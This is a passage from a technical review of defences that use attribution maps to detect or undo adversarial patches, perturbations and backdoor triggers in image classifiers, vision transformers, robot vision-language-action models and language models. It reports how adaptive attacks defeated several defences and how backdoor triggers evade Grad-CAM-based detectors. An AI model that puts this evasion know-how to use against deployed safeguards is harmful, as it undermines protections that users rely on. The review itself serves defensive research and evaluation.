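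That last result may partly reflect a limited search. Optimising a patch against SmoothGrad is slow, so Chen and colleagues averaged five noisy maps instead of the usual 50. One patch still took about 18 days, and they estimated 540 days for the full version. Attackers did better against the repainting stage when Jujutsu repainted only half of the box, succeeding between 28% and about 60% of the time depending on the dataset, but their success was close to zero when it repainted three quarters.

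Later experiments show that a region can control the prediction without standing out on the map. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested SentiNet against small optimised triggers in systems that adapt a pretrained vision model by adding learned pixels to its input. SentiNet wrongly accepted between 37.1% and 99.7% of the attacks, because Grad-CAM didn't locate the trigger accurately. *IAP* (2025) developed patches that people find hard to see. On one vision transformer, Swin Base, the Grad-CAM peak fell outside the patch in 81.3% of cases, so a defence that cut out the peak would usually have missed the patch.

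Results also changed when researchers tried a defence on a different attack. Chen and colleagues found that SentiNet detected 73% of adversarial patches on ImageNet, compared with 98.5% in its original test, which used a larger patch and a different network. They suggest that SentiNet sometimes removed the patch from the suspect region when it subtracted the maps of other classes.

Februus recovered only 0.2% of face images carrying adversarial patches, although the same code reproduced its published results on backdoors. The patches' attribution scores were often below Februus's fixed threshold. Jujutsu recovered 37.26% on the same dataset, using a GAN that Chen and colleagues had trained for only a week. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* found that backdoors that alter the attribution map itself also defeat Februus.

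### Vision transformers and robots

Most of the early tests used convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the image into small tiles and combines information from them through many parallel attention patterns, called heads. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that these models have no single equivalent of the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM uses. Researchers have to choose which internal values to treat as the map and how to combine them across tiles, heads and layers, so two defences that both use "Grad-CAM" on a transformer may cut out different regions.

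The basic approach can still work. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) placed a black square over the peak of an explanation heatmap and found that attack success fell sharply. But the square was the same size as the trigger, and a defender wouldn't normally know that size exactly.

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads without computing an attribution map. On clean images, different heads attend to different places. With a visible trigger, nearly all of them attend to the same spot, while a faint trigger blended across the image makes some heads focus narrowly and others broadly. DetectViT measures how similar the heads' patterns are and how much their spread varies, then flags images whose values fall far outside the range measured on 64 to 128 clean images. In one attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it detected every triggered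 image and falsely flagged 0.17% of clean images. It offers a way to detect spread-out triggers that Februus can't repaint, but it doesn't restore the correct answer.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) also applies the locate-and-remove idea, this time to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its defense checks whether the camera image agrees with the robot's own position sensors. If they disagree, it uses SmoothGrad to find the image regions responsible. The resulting map highlights both the patch and the robot's arm, since both affect the comparison, and the map alone can't show which to remove. The defense therefore uses the position data to work out where the arm should be, excludes that area and masks the model's attention to the rest of the suspect region.

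*TrustVLA* (2026) looks for a small region whose removal sharply lowers a suspicion score, then repaints that region. As a control, it also repaints the exact trigger region, which a real defender wouldn't know. The difference between the two results estimates how much the defence could improve by locating the trigger more accurately. If the robot still fails after the exact region is repainted, the repainting may have disturbed something it needs to see for its task.

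## Does feedback protect against small adversarial perturbations?

Patch defences work by finding the region an attacker has changed. Many attacks instead change almost every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice, which leaves no region to cut out.

A linear model shows how such small changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose the true class's lead over another class is a weighted sum of these values, every weight has a size of 0.001, and an attacker may change each value by up to 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving every value in the harmful direction lowers the lead by

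$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{4}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

That is enough to overturn a lead of 1.5, although each value contributes less than a thousandth of one percent of the shift. To restore the right answer, a defence would have to undo the changes to more than a third of the values. A gradient map wouldn't help find those values, because a linear model's gradient is the same before and after the attack.

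In a deep network the map can change, but a successful attack also makes the first prediction wrong. The map then shows the evidence for the wrong class, and keeping that evidence leads to the confirmation problem described earlier.

### Pixel deflection

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) found that most attacks alter pixels across the whole image, largely regardless of where the object is, whereas classifiers respond mainly to the object. Their defence therefore disturbs the background more than the object.

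To locate the object, it uses class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Since the top class may be wrong, it combines the maps of the five most probable classes $c_1, \ldots, c_5$ and halves the weight at each rank:

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}}{2^i}$$

The top class still supplies about half of the total weight, which may do little harm when the wrong class resembles the right one. In 38% of cases, the class predicted for the attacked image had ranked second for the clean image. ImageNet's closest pairs of classes include Indian and African elephants, and a map for either would probably cover the same animal.

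The software then picks a pixel at random and, with probability $1 - \hat{M}$, replaces it with a nearby pixel, where $\hat{M}$ is scaled to a maximum of 1. It repeats this 100 times, which alters at most about 0.1% of the image. It then applies a denoising filter before the classifier predicts again.

In the first tests, one of the strongest attacks then available cut a ResNet-50's accuracy to 4.8% on ImageNet photographs that the network had originally classified correctly. Pixel deflection, using a majority vote over ten runs, raised it to 98.0%, while accuracy on the unattacked photographs fell from 100% to 98.9%.

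The map contributed little to this correction. Across four attacks, replacing pixels without a map or the filter corrected 73.5% to 93.1% of the fooled images. Adding the map changed these figures by −0.3 to +3.2 percentage points, or 1.5 points on average.

All the attacks targeted the classifier alone. Prakash and colleagues had also chosen a replacement step with no usable gradient, so that attackers couldn't calculate how to get past it. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) substituted an approximation for that step and attacked the complete system. Accuracy fell to 0% with changes of at most 4/255, a tighter limit than the original tests had used. The new attacks also made the defended classifier choose a particular wrong class 97% of the time, counting an attack as successful only if it worked in nine runs out of ten.

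### Attribute-steered detection

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried to detect attacks on a face recogniser rather than correct them. They assumed that a genuine identification depends on features people can recognise, such as the eyes and nose, while an attack works through neurons that respond to other features.

To find the neurons associated with the nose, they pasted other people's noses into a photograph and kept the neurons whose activation changed most. They then pasted the original nose into other photographs and kept the neurons whose activation changed least. They called the neurons that passed both tests "witnesses" for the nose, and ten training images were enough to identify them.

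At inference, the system runs the original network and a copy that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons. If the two identify different people, the system flags the image. The witnesses are the same for every photograph, so the system does not compute an attribution map for each input.

Tao and colleagues reported that the method, which flags an image when two networks disagree about it, detected 94% of attacks of seven kinds and wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary photographs. A rival detector caught 55% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 23.3% of ordinary photographs. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), which describes the method, interprets a disagreement as a sign that the original prediction did not depend on features people can understand. The false alarms count against that interpretation, because they show that the networks also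 disagree about some unaltered photographs.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found that AmI is not robust. Its detection rate fell to 0% on attacks that could cause any wrong identification, even when each pixel value changed by at most 0.01. Carlini built the attacks against the original network alone and kept trying until that network and AmI's modified version made the same mistake, which took a median of 25 attempts.

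That number helps reconcile the two results. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 would mean about 3% of attempts succeed and the detector stops the other 97%. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore get past the detector every time, even though it stops nearly all single attempts.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputes part of this verdict. It reports that the detector is very sensitive to its settings and still works against Carlini's attack with different ones. It also objects that Carlini counted only missed attacks. But the new settings still need testing against an attacker who knows them.

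### Nine defences, tested again

Neither failure was unusual. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defences that adjust the input or the network for each prediction. It compared each with its static model, the same classifier without the adjustment.

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks limited to 8/255, or 2/255 for activation correction. It lists inference time as a multiple of the static model's. When Croce and colleagues repeated the original test of activation correction, they measured 34.5% accuracy instead of the original 50%.

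| Defence | Inference time | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy on retesting | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (stabilising layer) | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Activation correction | 59× | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
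| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Discriminator-based repair | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The first five defences started from static models that already resisted attacks well. None improved on its static model, and four did worse. The last four started from models with almost no resistance and raised accuracy under attack, in one case by 33.7 points. But all four stayed well below 50%, which a static network can exceed if it is trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

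None of the nine defences uses an attribution map in the ordinary sense, though two come close because they change the image using gradients computed for that image. Croce and colleagues cite one defence that does use an attribution map, Attribution Guided Sharpening, but did not test it.

Anti-adversary is an almost pure case of the confirmation problem, because it adjusts the image to raise the network's confidence in its first prediction. Apart from rare numerical errors, this can't change the predicted class, so the defended network makes the same mistakes as the static one. The apparent 12.6-point gain arose because very high confidence leaves attack software with little gradient to follow. An attack that used only the predicted label removed the entire gain.

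Hedge Defense adjusts the image to increase the loss summed over every label, an approach similar to the all-class gradient in introspective learning. The idea is that a wrong prediction should be easier to change than a right one. The method lowered accuracy by two points on the model in the table and barely changed it on two others.

### How to test a defence that adapts

Several of the figures are inflated because AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, returns the original image when it fails to cause an error. Some researchers ran it on the static model and then tested the defended model on the images it returned. When the static model resisted attacks well, most of those images were unaltered. SODEF scored 60.9% on images produced this way, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also kept the altered images from failed attacks.

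They recommend the following steps.

1. Attack the static model and test the full defence on the results. Include altered images that did not fool the static model, since they may lie close to the boundary between two classes.
2. Try attacks that need only the system's scores or labels.
3. Use gradients to attack the whole system, with several loss functions and starting points.
4. Where a step has no useful gradient, replace it with an approximation when calculating the attack.
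5. If the defence is random, average the gradients over many runs or fix the random numbers.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence and check that it does better than the general ones.

The tester should then count an image as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but cause errors on entirely different images, the combined accuracy is 20%.

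Less thorough tests can show that a defence fails, but not that it works. In *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM maps to mask images, then retrained a classifier on the masked images. One version removed features that appeared in the original classifier's map but not in a stronger network's. With this version, the retrained classifier's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0% at every attack limit from 0.02 upwards. A better attack could hardly lower that accuracy, so this test is enough to reject the method.

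Another version, which blurred the less important regions, was about as accurate as guessing under PGD attack, though Longwei Wang and colleagues report a large improvement. At a perturbation limit of 0.10, it scored 9.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for the original classifier. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so giving every image the same label would score 10%. Accuracy also stayed between 9.3% and 10.5% as the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.10, although stronger attacks should cause more errors. On CIFAR-100, where guessing scores 1%, accuracy was between 0.74% and 1.20%. These results suggest a problem with the attack or the classifier more than they suggest protection.

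*Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* (Kao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests two ways to restore the correct label after an attack. The experiments assume a perfect detector that passes every attacked image, and no others, to the correction step. One method uses Grad-CAM to find the region that supports the wrong class, then deletes or blurs some of its pixels. The other, based on iGOS, searches for a mask that lowers the wrong class's score and uses it to blend the image with a blurred copy.

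Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM with blurring restored the right label for 35.2% of attacked images, the iGOS method for 77.8%, and an autoencoder, which uses no explanation, for 62.4%. On a 15-class subset of ImageNet, the iGOS method restored the right label for 57.1% and the autoencoder for 70.8%, but iGOS combined with JPEG compression reached 92.9%.

So a map can help undo some attacks on a classifier when the attacker has ignored the defence. But the perfect detector also shows that the first prediction is wrong, which no map does. In a two-class task, knowing this would be enough to identify the correct class. With more classes, a natural control is to return the network's second-ranked class, but Kao and colleagues did not include it. Their detector also raised no false alarms, whereas a real system would sometimes apply the correction to a clean image and push the network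 away from a correct prediction.

### Interpretability-Guided Defense

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) followed much of this advice. They first examined how attacks affect neurons in five adversarially trained networks. In successful attacks, the activation of neurons important to the true class fell by 33% on average, while that of neurons important to the wrong class rose by 33%. Other neurons hardly changed. To limit this shift, their defence switches off neurons that matter little to the predicted class.

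Before deployment, it ranks the neurons in one late layer by their importance to each class. One way to do this is to switch off each neuron $j$ in turn and measure the average fall in the score of class $c$ on images of that class:

$$\Delta_c^{[j]} = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y = c}\big[f_c(x) - f_c^{[j]}(x)\big]$$

Here $f_c^{[j]}$ is the score with neuron $j$ switched off. This leave-one-out ranking took about 28 minutes for 512 neurons. A faster ranking took two minutes. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether a neuron responds most strongly to images that match the class name.

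For CIFAR-10, the defence keeps the top 50 neurons for each class. It then classifies each image in two passes.

1. In the first pass, it adds a small amount of random noise to the image and runs the ordinary network. It divides the logits by 0.01 before converting them to probabilities, so a lead of 0.1 becomes a lead of 10 and, with two classes, the top class gets more than 99.99% of the weight.
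2. In the second pass, it runs the network on the original image and multiplies the neurons' activations by the masks for the classes, weighted by those probabilities. In practice, this keeps the 50 neurons for the class that came first and switches off nearly all the others.

The image determines which mask the defence uses, but the masks themselves are fixed. They are therefore not attribution maps for the current input.

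The next table shows worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three adversarially trained networks. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks. Six of the attacks are designed against the static model and then applied to the defended one. The first row gives percentage accuracy without a defence, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

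| Defence | Inference time | ResNet-18, OAAT training | ResNet-18, DAJAT training | WideResNet, TRADES-AWP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 51.01 | 52.45 | 56.12 |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | −0.33 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| SODEF | 2× | −0.34 | +0.50 | −0.07 |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Interpretability-Guided, CLIP ranking | 2× | +1.34 | +0.91 | +1.34 |
| Interpretability-Guided, leave-one-out | 2× | +1.29 | +0.89 | +1.76 |

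Interpretability-Guided Defense was the only one to improve all three networks. Across all six networks tested on CIFAR-10, it gained 0.89 points (89 of the 10,000 test images) to 1.76 points, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.6 points. Worst-case gains were 0.63 to 3.00 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.86 points on ImageNet.

These gains add to those from adversarial training, which provided most of the robustness. The defence needs no training of its own, but the network still has to be trained to resist attacks first.

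Kulkarni and Weng also removed parts of the defence to find out which ones mattered. These results are for the WideResNet.

| Mask | Noise in first pass | Clean accuracy | Standard AutoAttack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| None | Yes | 84.93 | 56.19 | 56.14 |
| Random neurons | Yes | 85.33 | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| CLIP ranking | No | 85.09 | 59.00 | 56.12 |
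| CLIP ranking | Yes | 84.98 | 60.26 | 57.46 |
| Leave-one-out | No | 85.33 | 58.59 | 56.12 |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | 85.17 | 59.61 | 57.88 |

Masks of random neurons made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the ranking matters. The ablation doesn't include a mask computed from the current image's own gradients, so it doesn't show whether a true attribution map would do better or worse than the fixed ranking.

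The rows without noise show the confirmation problem in a real network. If an attack fools the static model, the noiseless first pass gives the same wrong class. The defence then keeps that class's neurons, and the second pass repeats the error. Worst-case accuracy is therefore the same as without the defence, although the CLIP version scores 2.8 points higher under standard AutoAttack. An attacker could remove that gain by attacking the static model.

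Noise helps because it sometimes changes the first prediction back to the right class, so the second pass uses the right mask. Noise alone doesn't help (second row). The defence needs both a first prediction that is harder for an attacker to control and a ranking that makes good use of that prediction.

The true benefit may be smaller than the gains in the tables. When the gradient attacks used ten times as many starting points, and some used twice as many steps, the CLIP version's gain over the DAJAT-trained ResNet-18 fell from 2.31 to 1.42 points, and the leave-one-out version's gain fell from 2.03 to 1.48 points.

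Attacks aimed directly at the defence were also weaker than attacks created against the static model and then applied to the defence. With the CLIP ranking on the WideResNet, direct AutoAttack left 60.26% accuracy, while the strongest transferred attack left 57.53%. Croce and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning, because an attack designed for the full system should do better. Dividing the logits by 0.01 could be one cause. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives the other class a weight of about $e^{-100}$, so a small change to the image has almost no effect on the mask, and a gradient attack gets almost no gradient through it. Kulkarni and Weng checked for misleading gradients and found that an attack using only the system's scores was weaker than AutoAttack. That is reassuring about the second pass, but it is weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could change the mask.

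The largest gain reported on CIFAR-10 is also inconsistent with the individual attack results. For the leave-one-out ranking on the WideResNet, the reported worst-case accuracy is 57.88%, but accuracy under one of the nine attacks is only 57.32%. Accuracy under all nine attacks together can't be higher than under any one of them, unless the figures come from different random runs. If 57.32% is right, the gain on that network is at most 1.20 points instead of 1.76.

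## Do attribution signals help language and vision-language models?

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also takes an image, which an encoder divides into patches and turns into image tokens. Attribution scores each prompt token or image region, and adding up the token scores in a sentence or retrieved document gives a score for the whole passage. Because the model chooses each output token separately, each word of the answer can have its own set of attribution scores.

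### Attention, gradients and relevance

The cheapest signal is attention, because the model computes it anyway. In the simplest version, described in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), the score of image token $i$ is its average attention weight over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$$

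Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$ is the weight that the output token at position $t$ gives to image token $i$.

An attention weight measures how much of a token's content the model mixes in, but that content may not affect the answer. Suppose the sky in a photograph gets a weight of 0.9 and a street sign gets 0.1, so the attention map ranks the sky first. If the sky's content adds nothing to the answer's logit and the sign's content would add 5 at a weight of 1, the sign contributes more, adding 0.5.

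Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) start from the output instead, so they reflect how the content affects it. But LRP scores can mislead too. *MIRROR* (2026) points out that the first token of a prompt can receive a disproportionate share of the relevance because every later token attends to it, and leaves that token out of its maps. A feedback system would need a similar correction to avoid acting on a token that has little to do with the question.

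### Guided Zoom

Looking again at the important part of an image is an idea that predates these models. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) applied it to photographs of birds, dogs and aircraft whose classes differ only in small details. An earlier method had fed the highlighted regions back into the same network, but Guided Zoom gives them to a second network trained on regions from correctly classified training images.

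For each of the first network's top five classes, the software computes a map and cuts out a patch around its peak. It then covers the peak with a black square, computes a new map and cuts out another patch, and does this once more. The final score for class $c$ is

$$T_c = 0.4\,p_c + 0.3\,q_0^c + 0.2\,q_1^c + 0.1\,q_2^c$$

where $p_c$ is the first network's probability for the class and $q_0^c$, $q_1^c$ and $q_2^c$ are the second network's probabilities for it on the three patches.

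The first network might give 0.5 to one bird species and 0.4 to another. If the second network then gives the first species 0.3 on each of that species' patches and the second species 0.8 on each of its own, the totals are 0.38 and 0.64, and the answer changes to the second species. Every candidate gets its own map, so the procedure doesn't just confirm the first answer.

With a ResNet-101 as the first network, Guided Zoom raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.4% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.5% on dogs and from 87.5% to 89.1% on aircraft. The correct dog breed was among the top five classes 98.9% of the time, so choosing better among those five could have added up to 12 points, of which Guided Zoom gained 1.6.

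The second network is also a ResNet-101 and processes up to 15 patches per image. Combining two trained networks, or processing the image at several scales, could explain part of the gain. The natural control would use patches from random positions, but Bargal and colleagues didn't report one.

### Cropping the image and asking again

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to vision-language models. The researchers first measured how well the models read small text in photographs, using the TextVQA question set. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, scored 50.7% when the region with the answer covered at least 5% of the image, but 39.4% when it covered less than 0.5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the correct region, which the researchers had marked by hand, raised the score for these smallest regions to 70.0%. The same kind of crop raised GPT-4o's score from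 65.8% to 75.6%.

They then compared attention on the correct region with attention on other regions of the same size. In most layers the correct region got more, by about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. This is encouraging for feedback because a vision-language model has the question to guide its attention before it answers, whereas a Grad-CAM map for a wrong class shows the evidence for that class. But a map that looks the same for right and wrong answers can't show which answers need correcting.

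The main version of their method works as follows.

1. The model reads the image and question, and the software records the attention $A(x,q)$ from the position where the answer begins to each image region.
2. The model reads the image again with a request $q'$ for a general description. Dividing the two maps, $A(x,q)/A(x,q')$, reduces the scores of regions that attract attention whatever the question.
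3. The software slides windows of several sizes across the map and picks one with a high total that drops when the window moves slightly.
4. It enlarges that part of the original image and adds the new image tokens to the old ones. The model then answers with both views.

Another version multiplies the attention weights by their positive gradients, and a third uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. The table shows percentage scores for the main version. InstructBLIP is another open model.

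| Benchmark | Average image width (pixels) | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with crop | InstructBLIP | InstructBLIP with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (tiny details) | 2,246 | 42.41 | 62.30 | 35.60 | 42.41 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 1,776 | 15.97 | 19.63 | 9.20 | 9.95 |
| TextVQA | 954 | 47.80 | 55.17 | 33.48 | 45.44 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 584 | 85.27 | 87.25 | 84.89 | 86.64 |
| A-OKVQA (general) | 581 | 59.01 | 60.66 | 60.06 | 61.28 |
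| GQA (general) | 578 | 60.48 | 60.97 | 49.41 | 49.75 |
| VQAv2 (general) | 577 | 75.57 | 76.51 | 76.25 | 76.84 |

The gains on V* and TextVQA are much larger than most gains from feedback in image classifiers, and resolution is a likely reason. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels. In a photograph 2,246 pixels wide, a letter 20 pixels across shrinks to 3. Cropping the original file gives the second pass pixels that the first never received, and so more information about the answer, whereas masking can only remove information. On the four benchmarks with images under 600 pixels wide, there is little lost detail to recover, and no gain in the table exceeds two points. DocVQA is an exception, perhaps because one crop shows only a small part of a page full of text.

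Cropping sometimes lowered scores. InstructBLIP's score fell slightly on VQAv2 with gradient-weighted attention, from 76.25% to 76.08%, and on DocVQA with pixel gradients, from 9.20% to 8.99%. For V*, an extra step divides each big image into blocks and computes a map for each. This step raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 47.64% to 62.30%, but it lowered InstructBLIP's by about five points with either gradient version, leaving it less than 2.2 points above its score without cropping. V* has only 191 questions, so five points is nine or ten answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that cropping helped least with questions about counting and about relations between objects, which often need more than one region of the image.

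On TextVQA, crops chosen by three separate vision models helped less than crops chosen from the model's own map. These external crops give the second pass the same kind of extra view without the attribution signal. They raised LLaVA-1.5's score by at most 1.6 points, compared with 7.4 for relative attention. For InstructBLIP, the best external crop gained 6.1 points, compared with 12.0 for relative attention. This is good evidence that the map chooses useful regions, although random and central crops would have been cleaner controls.

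The map is also far from perfect. Hand-marked crops raised LLaVA-1.5's average score by about 17 points on the TextVQA questions with a single marked region. Automatic cropping raised it by less than half as much on the full set.

The benefit is also smaller when a model can already take in more detail. LLaVA-NeXT, which accepts higher-resolution images, improved from 65.17% to 68.65% on TextVQA and from 58.11% to 61.78% on V*. Computing the crop took LLaVA-1.5 about 1.2 seconds per question on a graphics card, compared with 0.17 seconds to generate one token.

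### Shifting relevance toward the image

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as hallucination. One possible cause is that the model relies too much on the text and on what usually appears together in its training data. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, try to correct this with a method called LIME. (It is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.)

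For each new token, LIME uses LRP to compute the relevance $\Phi_i$ of every input token. It then makes small temporary changes $\Delta$ to the keys and values, the internal vectors that attention works with, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal P} \log \frac{e^{\Phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Phi_k/\tau}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\Delta \,\|\, p)$$

The set $\mathcal P$ contains the image tokens, the sum over $k$ also includes the text, and $\tau$ is a constant. The first term therefore rewards moving relevance from the text to the image. The second penalises differences between the new token probabilities $p_\Delta$ and the original ones $p$. LIME takes seven gradient steps, generates the token and then discards the changes.

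The next table gives percentages before and after. Its last two columns come from captions that the models wrote.

| Model | POPE accuracy | Sentences naming an absent object | Recall of objects in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.83 → 87.89 | 52.0 → 42.7 | 75.2 → 72.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 83.70 → 87.25 | 46.0 → 44.5 | 64.3 → 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.34 → 86.40 | 25.6 → 21.2 | 55.1 → 56.5 |

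LIME reduced unsupported statements in all three models. LLaVA-1.5's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, so part of its reduction may come from saying less. LIME raised POPE scores by eight points for LLaVA-1.5 and about one for Qwen2.5-VL. For the newest model tested, a small open model from 2026 called MiniCPM-o 4.5, accuracy on one version of POPE rose from 92.2% to 93.85%. LIME also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.19% to 63.36% on the easiest version of a test about which sounds a recording contains.

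Allouche and Keshet ran the control that most feedback studies lack. They moved relevance toward a random set of tokens, equal in number to the image tokens, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Accuracy on POPE was 83.35%, compared with 83.24% for the unmodified model and 90.44% for LIME. Moving relevance away from the image lowered accuracy to 82.65%. So the optimisation steps alone didn't produce LIME's gain.

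This control is harder to interpret because LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens. If the prompt has 60 text tokens, about 91% of a random selection would be image tokens anyway. Surprisingly, such a similar target removes the entire gain, so the result is worth replicating.

The description of the test set also doesn't match the scores. Allouche and Keshet say they used only questions about objects that were present, so the right answer was always yes. On such a set, any change that made the model answer yes more often would look like an improvement. But an accuracy of 83.24% on that set would imply an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 90.9%, and they report 83.12%. If the set included absent objects, the control is more convincing than their description suggests.

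LIME scored 90.27% on the easiest version of POPE but made LLaVA-1.5 about nine times slower. With five steps instead of seven, it scored 88.78% and was still almost seven times slower than the plain model. MemVR, which modifies the model's internal representations without LRP, scored 88.5% and added only 4% to the running time. MemVR therefore achieved most of LIME's improvement over the plain model without using attribution.

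### Choosing words by their attribution

In text, a developer often knows which part of the prompt ought to matter. Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Decoding*, use this knowledge to choose among possible next tokens. Their method takes the five most probable tokens and drops any with a probability below 0.05. For each remaining candidate $c$, it uses LRP to find how much relevance falls on a chosen region $R$, such as the instruction, and picks

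$$y_t = \arg\max_{c \in C_t} \sum_{\omega \in R} r_\omega(c)$$

where $C_t$ is the set of candidates and $r_\omega(c)$ is the relevance of component $\omega$ to the candidate's logit.

Suppose the instruction requires the word "royal" in a description of Edinburgh. After "famous for its", the model might give "festival" a probability of 0.6 and "royal" 0.1. If the instruction contributes 0.4 to the logit of "festival" and 2.1 to that of "royal", the method picks "royal". Forbidden words tend to get negative relevance from the instruction, so the same rule helps avoid them. The method can't produce a word the model ranks too low to be a candidate.

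Komorowski and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of checkable instructions. In the table, "followed" is the percentage of answers that satisfied every instruction. "Useful" multiplies this percentage by the quality of those answers, which another language model judged. Greedy decoding is the baseline. Context-aware decoding, which uses no attribution, compares the model's predictions with and without the instruction.

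| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: followed | Useful | Qwen 2.5 7B: followed | Useful | Gemma 3 4B: followed | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66.0 | 53.7 | 63.2 | 46.8 | 84.7 | 69.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 73.9 | 53.7 | 67.3 | 45.4 | 81.0 | 59.3 |
| Attribution, input × gradient | 70.8 | 57.9 | 65.6 | 49.1 | 80.6 | 69.8 |
| Attribution, LRP | 79.1 | 57.9 | 70.1 | 47.2 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
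| Attribution, LRP at high entropy only | 74.5 | 56.9 | 70.4 | 49.7 | 86.7 | 70.6 |

LRP made all three models follow instructions more often, but their answers got worse. For example, when asked to write a riddle without commas that included two given words, Llama with LRP wrote one long, ungrammatical sentence. On the combined measure, using LRP at every step raised Llama's score by 4.2 points, barely changed Qwen's and lowered Gemma's by 2.3. Using LRP only when the model's entropy was high improved scores by 0.9 to 3.2 points over greedy decoding.

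The row for input × gradient, a simpler attribution method, is a fair test of whether the quality of the map matters, because this method needs the same kind of backward pass for each candidate. LRP was clearly better for instruction following, but on the combined measure the two tied for Llama, and input × gradient scored higher for Qwen and Gemma. Komorowski and colleagues didn't test a random choice among the same candidates, which would show how much simply departing from the top token contributes. Ordinary random sampling is a rough substitute, and all three models followed fewer instructions with it than with greedy decoding.

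They also used the method to answer factual questions from a supplied document, treating the document as the region. Llama's recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the response, rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on TriviaQA, from 83.5% to 87.9% on Natural Questions and from 52.4% to 59.8% on HotpotQA. Context-aware decoding did worse on all three. However, recall doesn't fall when a response adds false statements, and a longer answer is more likely to include the right words.

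Without a document, the region was a set of attention heads that seem to retrieve facts stored in the model. Recall on HotpotQA rose from 34.6% to 39.6%, but on Natural Questions it fell from 63.6% to 63.0%. A high attribution signal from a fact-retrieving component doesn't make a candidate true. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how much a candidate's probability depends on a group of layers by switching those layers off, then trains a small network to estimate the result during generation. In its example, the correct answer is Estonia, and the method lowers the score of "Finland" because that candidate's attribution signal is high. Komorowski and colleagues' rule would instead favor a candidate with a high signal. Whether a high signal should raise or lower a candidate's score depends on the components and has to be learned from other examples.

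### Steering attention

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, a method that directly increases a model's attention to the prompt words a user marks as important. Across four difficult tasks, LLaMA-7B's accuracy was 22% higher on average with PASTA than with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Because a person supplies the signal, PASTA isn't explanation feedback as it stands. An automatic version would have to find the important words itself, and its mistakes would affect the answer.

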